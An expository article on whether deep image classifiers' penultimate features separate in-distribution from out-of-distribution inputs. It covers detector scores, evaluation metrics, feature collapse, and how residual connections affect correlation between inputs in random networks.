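# Whether deep network features separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs, and how architecture affects it

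## Features, unfamiliar inputs and how separation is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising which inputs to a deployed machine-learning model come from a different source than its training data. Inputs from the training source are in-distribution (ID), and all others are out-of-distribution (OOD). A standard classifier has no "none of these" option, so a network trained to sort photographs into ten categories will assign one of those categories to a picture of something else, often with high probability. Many detectors try to catch such inputs using the values the network computes before it produces its answer. This can work only if those values differ between ID and OOD inputs.

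### A photo classifier and some house numbers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. SVHN contains house numbers from street-view photographs. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 has no class for house numbers, so every answer it gives on SVHN is wrong, and a good detector would flag every SVHN image.

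Take ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers go in. Layer after layer transforms them, until the second-to-last layer (the penultimate layer) holds a vector of 512 numbers. These are the image's features, written z below, and the part of the network that turns the image into z is the feature extractor. What remains is a small linear classifier. It has a weight vector w and an offset b for each class, computes a score for class c as w_c·z + b_c, and turns the ten scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

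$$p_c = \frac{e^{w_c^\top z + b_c}}{\sum_j e^{w_j^\top z + b_j}}$$

The largest of the ten probabilities is the network's confidence. The final classifier receives nothing about the image except z.

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, divides the OOD sets for CIFAR-10 into near and far groups according to how unfamiliar the images are. The near sets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, also show single objects but from other classes, such as apples and bottles. The far sets are SVHN, the handwritten digits of MNIST, texture patterns and scenes, which differ both in meaning and in low-level image statistics. CIFAR-100 is especially close to CIFAR-10 because the images in both come from the same parent collection. *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, described near sets as differing only in meaning and far sets as also differing visibly in the kind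 of image. Later work, such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), still uses the grouping.

A blurry photograph of a dog still counts as ID, however odd it looks, because "dog" is one of the classes. ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much that similarity in meaning is no longer a usable criterion, so the benchmark sorts its OOD sets for ImageNet by how hard they are to detect in practice. The labels "near" and "far" therefore don't measure distance, in feature space or otherwise.

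### Why confidence is a poor alarm

The simplest detector flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this as a baseline and found that it ranks inputs surprisingly well, since OOD inputs tend to get lower confidence than correctly classified ones. But the confidence value is misleading if taken literally, since the paper's MNIST classifier gave random noise an average confidence of 91%.

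Results are similar for the house-number images in SVHN. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained an ordinary ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured an average confidence of 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on SVHN. The lower average is still high enough that it gives little indication that the SVHN images belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes.

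They also proved the stronger result that multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger factor drives a ReLU network's confidence towards 1, under a very mild condition on the weights. ReLU, the activation used in most image networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. As the factor grows, the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the gaps between the class scores grow in proportion to the factor, and the softmax converts them into a confidence that approaches 1.

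The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum. Still, when Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and forced it back into the valid pixel range, their CIFAR-10 network classified 99.9% of the resulting images with more than 95% confidence.

Another weakness of the softmax is that its probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. Ten scores have nine independent differences, so in a space of 512 features there are at least 503 independent directions along which z can move any distance without changing the probabilities. An image can therefore have features quite unlike those of any training image and still get a confident answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, similarly noted that confidence is high wherever an input lies far from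 the boundary between classes, even where there is no training data, and turned to the features for that reason.

Low confidence is also ambiguous, because the image may be unfamiliar or may be an ordinary smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, added ambiguous digits to MNIST and used pictures of clothing as the OOD set. The entropy of the softmax (how evenly it spreads probability over the classes) separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, as it should, but its values for clothing were spread across the whole range.

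In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argued that scaling up an image without limit is an artificial way to make an outlier. On ordinary image sets, they wrote, a deep network's filters respond weakly to pictures that lack the patterns they were tuned to, so the feature vector is shorter, its features appear in unusual combinations, and confidence drops. They are probably right that softmax confidence detects unfamiliar inputs better than its reputation suggests. But the mechanism they describe affects the features before it affects confidence, and a detector can use those features directly.

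### Three scores computed from features

The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues starts from the average feature vector of each class, μ_c, computed over the training images. It then measures how the training features scatter around their own class averages, pooling all N training images into one covariance matrix:

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

For a new image with features z, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that scatter:

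$$s_{\text{Maha}}(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to displacements in directions where the training features vary less. Suppose the features have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A displacement of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score in the first direction and 25 in the second. There is a textbook reason to expect this score to suit a classifier's features. If each class is a Gaussian cloud and all the clouds have the same shape, the class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. The converse is not true, so a softmax classifier need not have Gaussian features. *MahaVar* (2026) builds on the same class averages and penultimate-layer features.

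Gaussian feature density, which Mukhoti and colleagues use, lets every class cloud have its own shape Σ_c and adds the clouds up, weighted by the share π_c of training images in each class:

$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal N(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c),\qquad s_{\text{dens}}(z)=-\log q(z)$$

Here 𝒩 is the Gaussian density, and a low density gives a high score. *probly* (2026) describes the method in the same terms. If all classes had the same shape and size and z lay close to only one of them, this score would rank images just as the Mahalanobis score does. A separate covariance matrix for each class is harder to estimate than a pooled one. With 512 features, each matrix has 131,328 separate entries, and CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per class to estimate them from, compared with 50,000 for the pooled matrix.

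Both scores depend on the clouds being roughly Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test for this on a trained network and found that the features of each class fail it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It stores the feature vectors of all training images, each divided by its own length, does the same to the new vector, and takes the distance to the k-th closest:

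$$s_{\text{kNN}}(z)=\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-\frac{z_{(k)}}{\lVert z_{(k)}\rVert}\right\rVert$$

where z_(k) is the k-th nearest stored vector. For CIFAR-10 they used k = 50, so a few stray training images near the new one are not enough to make it look familiar. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine of the angle between the vectors instead, which gives the same ranking, because for vectors of length 1 the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine.

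All three are fitted only on ID data, because the averages, covariances and stored vectors come from training images. OOD data can still influence the settings. The full version of Lee and colleagues' method combines scores from several layers using weights learned on validation samples, and Zhang and colleagues allow detectors to be tuned on a small OOD validation set whose classes do not appear in the test. A published result for a "feature distance" may therefore partly reflect this tuning.

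### AUROC and the false-positive rate

A score becomes a detector once someone picks a threshold and flags every input that scores above it. To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect separation.

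In a small invented example, four CIFAR-10 images get the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four images of house numbers get 4, 5, 7 and 9. There are 16 ways to pair a house-number image with a CIFAR-10 image.

| House number's score | CIFAR-10 scores below it | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 4 |

Fourteen of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring these scores or taking their logarithms would not change it.

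The other common measure, the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR95), uses a single threshold and is defined in two ways. Sun and colleagues count ID inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs and report the share of OOD inputs also accepted. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so they set the threshold to flag 95% of OOD inputs and report the share of ID inputs also flagged. This choice affects FPR95 but not AUROC.

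With only four images on each side, 95% has to mean all four. A threshold just above 6 passes all four CIFAR-10 images but also two of the four house numbers, a false positive rate of 0.5. A threshold just below 4 flags all four house numbers but also one CIFAR-10 image, a false positive rate of 0.25. Treating ID inputs as the positives, as in the first case, has the practical advantage that setting the threshold requires no OOD data. The figures below use this definition of FPR95.

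Using the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Hein and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.850 and an FPR95 of 0.783 on SVHN. Despite the fairly high AUROC, a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images also accepts more than three quarters of the SVHN house numbers. The same network reached an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-100, so the "far" set was no easier for it than the "near" one. With a different ResNet, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.899 on SVHN from confidence and 0.939 from the plain Mahalanobis score on the penultimate features. The AUROC rose by only 0.04, but the share of house numbers accepted at the 95% threshold fell from about 68% to 45%.

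### Feature collapse, and two questions

Reading the features directly does not help if the feature extractor has already put house numbers where the photographs are. Feature collapse is the name for this: the mapping of OOD inputs to the region of feature space that ID inputs occupy. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate it with a toy problem in two dimensions. Two blobs of points are the classes, a grid of unrelated points surrounds them, and a star marks one grid point well away from both blobs. An unconstrained network, after training, squeezes the whole plane onto a single line, and the star ends up on top of one of the classes. (Neural collapse is a different phenomenon, in which the features of ID inputs shrink towards one point per class late in training.)

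When collapse is complete, no later processing of the features can separate the inputs. If a house number and a photograph of a truck have the same features z, any score computed from z is the same for both. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) therefore say in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that collapse makes detection from high-level features impossible. In real networks the overlap is usually partial, so the question is how much of a detector's failure it explains.

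Pearce and colleagues tried to estimate how much in-distribution and OOD features overlap. They trained ResNet-18 on each of five image datasets in turn, used the other four as OOD, and scored the features with a Gaussian mixture density. They attributed the remaining shortfall from perfect AUROC to overlapping features. This shortfall averaged 7.4 percentage points and was 10.7 for CIFAR-10. But the attribution assumes that the fitted density is close to the true one. A poorly fitted mixture could produce the same 10.7-point shortfall even if the features of house-number images were distinct from those of CIFAR-10.

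Features may retain the difference between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs even if a detector fitted only on ID data can't find it. One way to test whether they retain it is to train a simple classifier on features from both sets, labeled as ID or OOD. If the classifier separates new examples well, the difference is there, but this doesn't show whether a detector could find it without OOD examples.

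A detector can separate ID from OOD inputs poorly even when their features are well separated. Suppose, as an idealised case, that the ID features form a Gaussian cloud in 512 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the OOD features form an identical cloud shifted by 4 along one coordinate. A detector that uses only that coordinate has an AUROC of about 0.998. The Mahalanobis score sums the squares of all 512 coordinates. This sum averages 512 for ID inputs, with a standard deviation of about 32, and only 528 for OOD inputs, so the AUROC drops to about 0.64 even though the features are the same.

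*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that trained networks have much the same problem, because only a few feature dimensions are useful for detection and these typically cannot be identified without OOD data.

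## Why training on labels makes different inputs look alike

Training a classifier lowers its cross-entropy loss, which for one image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. That probability depends on the features z only through the class scores w_c·z + b_c. Two feature extractors that lead to the same scores on every training image therefore have the same loss, even if only one extractor's features reflect the background and lighting.

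Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves a general version of this. If we append an extra number to any network's features, such as the image's average brightness, and give it zero weight in the final classifier, the predictions and the loss stay the same, but the features now include brightness. Removing that number again also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss therefore doesn't determine whether a network keeps or discards information that isn't needed to predict the labels. If such information disappears during training, something else must be the cause, such as the architecture or a penalty on the weights.

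### A far-away point that lands on a class

Suppose the inputs are points (x₁, x₂) in a plane, drawn from two Gaussian classes centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The classes differ only along the horizontal axis, so a feature extractor that outputs only the horizontal coordinate, z = x₁, keeps all the information a classifier could use.

The point (2, 50) lies 100 standard deviations from the nearest class, but its feature is z = 2, the centre of the right-hand class. Its Mahalanobis distance in feature space is therefore zero, which makes it look more typical than almost every training point. A classifier with a weight of 3 on z assigns it to the right-hand class with a probability of 99.8%. The projection hides only vertical displacements, though. The point (50, 0) has z = 50, so any feature distance would flag it, although the classifier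 is even more confident about it than about (2, 50).

If the extractor kept both coordinates and the classifier gave the second one zero weight, the predictions would not change, but the squared Mahalanobis distance of (2, 50) would be 10,000. One reason training might drop the second coordinate is weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights that is common in image classifiers. Let the second feature be αx₂. The classifier doesn't use it, so α doesn't affect the cross-entropy. Any nonzero α adds to the penalty, so the total loss is lowest at α = 0. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that, with this penalty, the best linear feature extractor responds only to the direction that separates the classes, so a shift at right angles to that direction leaves the features unchanged.

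Gradient descent shrinks α toward 0 gradually, and while α is small but not zero, the far-away point can still be detected. Suppose α is 0.02 when training stops. The point's second feature is then 1, which is small compared with the distance of 4 between the two classes, so a detector that uses ordinary distance may well miss it. But the standard deviation of the training points in that direction has also shrunk, to 0.01. The Mahalanobis score divides by this spread, so the point is still 100 standard deviations away.

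The figure with two Gaussian blobs in van Amersfoort and colleagues has the same setup as this example, except that the collapse onto a line came from training rather than from a hand-chosen projection. A toy figure can show that training sometimes produces collapse, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens with images.

### What the log determinant rewards

The same paper argues that one kind of training rewards collapse directly. A Gaussian process is a model that predicts the value at a new point from the values at similar training points, with a function called a kernel to measure similarity. With the usual kernels, its uncertainty goes back up far from the training data, which is attractive for OOD detection. Deep kernel learning places a Gaussian process on learned features, so the kernel compares f(x_i) with f(x_j) instead of comparing the raw inputs. Training adjusts the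 network and the Gaussian process together to maximise the log marginal likelihood of the training targets y:

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac12\log\lvert K+\sigma^2 I\rvert-\tfrac12\,y^\top(K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y+\text{const}$$

K is the kernel matrix, which contains the similarity of every pair of the N training points, and σ² is the noise variance. The last varying term measures how well the model fits the data, and the log determinant penalizes complexity.

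The kernel normally has an adjustable overall scale s, so we can write K + σ²I = sM. Setting the derivative of the log likelihood with respect to s to zero gives s = yᵀM⁻¹y/N, and at this value the fit term equals −N/2 whatever the features are. (van Amersfoort and colleagues take this step from Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk.) Only the log determinant then seems left to improve. If two training points have the same features, two rows of K are identical and its determinant is zero. If the noise also shrinks towards zero, the log determinant falls and the likelihood grows, both without limit. A flexible network can therefore raise its likelihood by moving points together.

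Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, object that s is not a constant. It depends on the features through M, and substituting it back gives

$$\log p(y) = -\tfrac N2\log\!\left(\tfrac1N\,y^\top M^{-1}y\right)-\tfrac12\log\lvert M\rvert+\text{const}$$

where the first term still depends on how well the features fit the targets. They add that the original argument would apply to almost any kernel. Ordinary Gaussian processes would then learn to treat all points as nearly identical and fit something close to a straight line, which they don't do in practice.

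Suppose there are two training points with similarity r, and the noise adds 0.01 to the diagonal of M, so that M has 1.01 on the diagonal and r elsewhere. As the points move together and r goes from 0 to 1, the log determinant falls whatever the targets are, but the change in the full log likelihood depends on the targets. It rises by 2.65 if both targets are 1, and falls by 2.65 if they are 1 and −1. So Wilson and colleagues are right that the objective doesn't favour merging everything, but it does favour merging points with the same target, and the gain still grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. This is a milder form of collapse, which removes the differences between inputs that aren't needed to predict the targets.

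The proof covers only training points. The matrix K has no row for an image of a house number, so the features of such an image depend on how the network extends beyond its training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues write in their abstract that the objective pushes "far-away" points onto the features of training points, which is more than their proof shows. They did find that their deep kernel models detected SVHN poorly without constraints on the network, but this doesn't follow from the proof alone.

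The argument also doesn't carry over to an ordinary classifier. Cross-entropy contains no kernel matrix or log determinant, and it depends on each training image's own class scores, not on how close two images are to each other. It can be very low whether the features of a class are bunched together or spread widely, as long as they're well on the correct side of the boundary. Any tendency to collapse in ordinary training has to come from indirect pressure, like that from weight decay in the example above.

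### Different images with the same output

It's difficult to find out which differences an ordinary network ignores, because its layers can't run backwards. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) got around this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* by building an image classifier in which every step is invertible. It turns an image into a vector with as many numbers as the image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the classifier ignores the rest. Its error on ImageNet was 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18.

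They joined the class scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse to construct an image. The resulting image has exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first picture but looks like the second. They could combine practically any content with any output. An ordinary ResNet-152 has no inverse, so they adjusted the pixels of one image by gradient descent until its class scores closely matched those of another, and found the same thing.

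The ignored numbers also carried information about the label. On MNIST, a separate classifier given only these numbers misclassified 0.34% of test digits, compared with 0.39% for the class scores. Cross-entropy training increases the information that the class scores carry about the label, but once the scores are good enough, using other clues brings no further gain. Jacobsen and colleagues tested this with a version of MNIST in which the position of one added pixel identified the digit. A ResNet made no errors on the training set but misclassified 73.8% of test images without the pixel. Because the pixel was enough to classify the training images, the network had learned almost nothing reliable about the digits' shapes.

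They also tried adding a loss term that penalises label information in the ignored numbers. The error of a classifier trained on those numbers rose from 0.34% to 27.7%, so the term removed most of the label information. On the images without the extra pixel, the invertible network's error fell from 57.1% to 34.7%.

These results are only limited evidence about OOD detection. The constructed images have the same class scores, but a network computes those scores from the penultimate features, which could still differ between the images in a ResNet. The invertible network is the opposite of a collapsed one, since no two images share the same full vector. It shows how much of an image can change without affecting the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, similarly notes that a probe, a small classifier trained on a network's activations,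 can find information that later computation never uses. Researchers also constructed these images deliberately, and ordinary photographs of something unfamiliar may not match any training image so exactly.

Training a classifier to be robust can increase this invariance. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that classifiers trained to keep the same output under small pixel changes are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to changes that alter what an image shows but not the classifier's output.

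### Training on a single domain

In CIFAR-10, some of an image's general appearance helps predict its label, since ships tend to appear with water and airplanes with sky. But if every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help predict which disease it shows. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Domain Feature Collapse* that a network trained on a single domain like this inevitably loses the information that would distinguish that domain from others.

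Their theorem uses mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero when the two are independent. They split the input x into domain features x_d and class features x_y and assume that these are independent. The features z must be sufficient, meaning that they retain everything the input reveals about the label y, and must minimise

$$\mathcal L = I(x;z)-\beta\,I(z;y)$$

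This is the information bottleneck objective. It rewards information about the label and penalizes all other information about the input, with β setting the balance. Under these assumptions, the optimal features satisfy I(x_d; z) = 0, because domain features don't help predict the label and keeping information about them adds to the penalty.

The penalty for keeping information is an assumption, and ordinary cross-entropy has no such term. Sevetlidis's construction shows that a classifier can keep any amount of extra information without changing its loss. Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that real training may not compress fully, but they still treat it as a variant of the objective with this penalty.

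The theorem also does not imply that OOD detection must fail, because mutual information is an average over a distribution, in this case the training distribution. If the network in the two-dimensional example also had a feature equal to max(0, |x₂| − 10), which two ReLU units can compute, that feature would be zero on practically all training points. It would carry essentially no information there, so it is consistent with the theorem. At the far-away point it would equal 40, which a detector could flag. Training would not encourage such a feature, but I(x_d; z) = 0 on X-rays does not imply that a photograph of a cat must have features similar to those of X-rays.

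The experiments are more informative than the theorem. They cover 11 single-domain datasets, including colon tissue, satellite images, food and playing cards. Yang, Kar and colleagues held out a third of the classes in each as in-domain OOD data and used MNIST, SVHN, textures, chest X-rays and several photograph collections as out-of-domain data. They fine-tuned two pretrained networks on the labels. One was a ResNet-50 and the other was DINOv2, a vision model originally trained without labels on a large, varied image collection. FPR95 here follows the OpenOOD convention of treating OOD images as the positives. Random guessing would give an FPR95 of 95%.

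| Network | Detector | FPR95, new classes from the same domain | FPR95, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, not fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 62.5% | 18.5% |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 65.4% | 43.0% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Nearest neighbours | 64.4% | 25.8% |
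| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Mahalanobis | 59.9% | 16.2% |
| ResNet-50, fine-tuned | Softmax confidence | 61.8% | 38.9% |

These averages cover ten of the datasets and exclude a set of rock photographs as an outlier. The first two rows give the most informative comparison because they share an architecture, starting weights and type of detector. Fine-tuning on single-domain labels made the features better at separating new classes within the domain but much worse at separating other domains. This is good evidence that training on labels can push unfamiliar images towards familiar ones, or at least make the two harder for a nearest-neighbour detector to tell apart.

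But the table also contradicts the strict form of the claim. If the features contained no domain information at all, no detector could do better than chance on other domains, and the Mahalanobis score does far better. For the colon images, softmax confidence on the fine-tuned ResNet-50 had an average FPR95 of 53.0% over eight out-of-domain sets, while the Mahalanobis score on the same network's features had 12.5%. Much of what looks like lost information in the first figure was still in the features. (The abstract gives the 53% as the result for MNIST, but it is the average over all eight sets. MNIST alone had 38.2%.)

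Yang, Kar and colleagues connect their measurements to the theory with Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a variable from a given amount of information about it. Good detection therefore proves that the features contain at least a certain amount of domain information, but poor detection doesn't prove that they lack it, because the detector may be failing to use it. They acknowledge this and say that they haven't measured I(x_d; z) = 0, which would mean that the features contain no domain information.

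Their fix adds a filter before the fine-tuned network and leaves its features unchanged. An image counts as OOD if its nearest-neighbour distance in the original DINOv2 features exceeds that of 99% of training images, and a detector on the fine-tuned network is applied to the rest. With nearest neighbours in both stages, the filter cut the ResNet-50's out-of-domain FPR95 from 25.8% to 2.5%. This shows that the information needed to detect these images is easy to find in DINOv2's features, but the fine-tuned features may still contain it.

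### Using a teacher network to preserve other differences

The 2026 paper by the same group, *Beyond the Class Subspace*, replaces the claim that domain information vanishes with a claim about geometry that they could measure. Training on one domain, they argue, concentrates the variation of the features in the few directions that separate the classes and shrinks all the others. They quantify this with the effective rank. If p_i is the share of the features' total variance that lies along the i-th principal direction, then

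$$r_{\text{eff}}=\exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Bigr)$$

If variance is spread equally over ten directions, the effective rank is 10, however many features there are. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, but for six of the eight datasets their effective rank was between 0.86 and 1.15 times the number of training classes. For the colon images, which had six training classes, it was 5.2.

Feature vectors still had a small component outside this subspace. In 28 of 30 runs on those six datasets, more of the feature vector lay outside the class directions for OOD images than for familiar ones. This resembles the example with α = 0.02, where a detector that measured each direction against its own spread could still easily find the far-away point. The paper argues that even the Mahalanobis score must fail if the component outside the class directions is tiny for both kinds of image, because in practice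 people add a small constant to the variances for numerical stability. In the example, adding 0.01 to each variance would cut the squared distance from 10,000 to 99, but the point would still be conspicuous.

To preserve more of these directions, the group trains the network alongside a frozen DINOv2, the teacher. For each training image they take the teacher's features, remove the directions along which the class averages differ, and keep the remainder. A small extra module learns to predict this remainder from the features of the network in training (the student), and the loss adds its error to the usual cross-entropy:

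$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\,\bigl(1-\cos(\text{prediction},\text{remainder})\bigr)$$

with λ = 1 in the main experiments. The student can predict the remainder only if its features still reflect differences between images of the same class, such as texture or style. It never sees an OOD image during training, and afterwards both the teacher and the extra module can go.

On the ResNet-50, the average out-of-domain FPR95 fell from 25.6% to 13.9% with the Mahalanobis score, from 35.0% to 22.7% with nearest neighbours, and from 51.3% to 42.2% with softmax confidence. For new classes within the domain, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis score also fell, from 70.1% to 59.1%. The effective rank rose in 39 of 40 runs, and for the colon images it went from 5.2 to 12.1. Since the detectors and the training images stayed the same, the improvement must come from the changed features, which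 supports the view that the plain label objective was part of the problem.

Distillation only partly fixes the problem. The teacher's own features gave an out-of-domain FPR95 of 1.1%, and when the student was itself a DINOv2, the Mahalanobis score hardly improved (from 22.3% to 21.5%). Effective rank also can't be the whole explanation. The rock photographs kept an effective rank about 62 times their number of classes, the highest ratio of all eight datasets, and *Beyond the Class Subspace* treats them as a case of mild collapse. Yet they were among the hardest in the group's 2025 experiments, with an out-of-domain FPR95 of 61.8% for nearest neighbours and 44.2% for the Mahalanobis score. The dataset's small size or its odd pictures, including one of a marble countertop, could hurt a detector without any collapse.

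### How much real networks keep

The information bottleneck describes an ideal, and researchers disagree about how closely real training approaches it. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) summarises the dispute. An early study of small networks found a long phase of training in which the hidden layers lose information about the input. Later work found no such phase in networks with ReLU, but another study then found it for tasks whose inputs contain irrelevant parts. The results depend heavily on the method used to estimate mutual information.

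Spiridonov and colleagues measure how well a simple decoder can reconstruct a layer's input from its output. In seven of nine ImageNet networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the share of the input's variance that the decoder could recover fell from about 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, excluding layers that process one pixel position at a time. These figures are lower bounds on what is recoverable, because a better decoder might recover more. They also describe single convolutions, so they don't count information that a residual connection carries around a convolution.

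Some of this information would be lost even without labels. Layers with random weights also lost information, and training increased the loss in some networks and reduced it in others. The best predictor of how much a layer lost was how many directions its input varied in compared with its number of output channels, which depends largely on the architecture.

A more direct test is to give different classes the same label and check whether the features still distinguish them. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five unnatural pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship, and trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels. A representation that kept only the label information would not distinguish airplanes from dogs. By the usual measures, the features formed five tight clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters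 that matched the original classes.

They then split each cluster in two with an unsupervised method and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier reached more than 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, close to what the same network achieves when it trains on all ten labels. The finer structure was still there after 1,000 passes through the training data. So the network had kept almost all the information that distinguishes the two classes in each pair, even though its labels never required it to. However, both classes were in the training data, which isn't true of OOD images.

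When Yang, Steinhardt and Hu used the 20 natural groups of CIFAR-100 as labels, the features mixed similar classes, such as bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept buses and trains apart from bicycles. If the same holds for unfamiliar classes, near-OOD images should be more at risk of collapse than far-OOD ones. The architecture also mattered, as the hidden classes showed up in the features of ResNet and DenseNet but not in those of VGG. VGG is an older design without the skip connections that the other two have, but the three networks also differ in other ways.

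## What depth and skip connections do to two inputs before any training

The skip connections that ResNet has and VGG lacks affect the features even before training, when the weights are still random. ResNet's skip connections, called residual connections, add a block's input x to the output of its layers, g(x), so the block outputs x + g(x). A layer in a plain network outputs only g(x). Random weights contain no information about labels, so if a random network makes two different inputs look alike, the cause must be the architecture and the scale of the weights.

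### The correlation map

Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out what happens to a pair of inputs in a very wide random network. Let h and h′ be the vectors of values that the two inputs produce at some layer, before the activation function. Their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$c=\frac{h^\top h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

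The correlation between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With enough neurons per layer, the randomness averages out, and the correlation at one layer determines the correlation at the next through a function called the correlation map.

The standard initialisation for ReLU networks, He initialisation, draws each weight from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/N, where N is the number of neurons feeding into the layer, and sets the biases to zero. ReLU removes half of the mean square and the factor of 2 restores it, so lengths stay the same from layer to layer. The correlation map is then

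$$c' = J(c)=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,(\pi-\arccos c)}{\pi}$$

as Yang, Pennington and colleagues (2019) write it in *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization*. The case c = 0 is easy to check by hand. Each neuron then receives two independent Gaussian values, one per input. If their variance is 1, a ReLU output averages 1/√(2π), so the product of the two outputs averages 1/(2π). The mean square of each output is 1/2. The new correlation is the ratio of these two numbers, 1/π or about 0.318. Two inputs at right angles have moved closer together simply because ReLU outputs are never negative.

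Now add a residual connection, so that the next vector is h + Wφ(h), where φ is ReLU and W is a fresh random matrix. With the same initialisation, the two terms have equal variance, and they are uncorrelated because W is random. The new correlation is therefore the average of the old one and the plain network's new one, (c + J(c))/2. Starting from c = 0, the two maps give:

| Layers or blocks | Plain network | Residual network |
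|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.159 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.281 |
| 3 | 0.605 | 0.376 |
| 10 | 0.872 | 0.708 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.987 |

These figures assume infinitely wide, fully connected layers with independent weights, no biases and no normalisation, and a residual branch as strong as the skip connection. Under those assumptions, both networks bring the two inputs closer together, but the residual network needs about twice as many layers to bring them equally close.

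A detector can still work when correlations are high if all differences shrink by the same factor. A Mahalanobis score would then undo the shrinkage, as it did for the far-away point with α = 0.02. But the map shrinks large differences more than small ones. For example, if one pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.9 and another has a correlation of 0, the squared distance between the second pair is ten times that between the first (for vectors of equal length it is proportional to 1 − c). This ratio falls to about 1.2 after 100 plain layers and to about 1.5 after 100 residual blocks. An unfamiliar input that started much further from the training data than the training inputs were from each other would end up hardly any further away.

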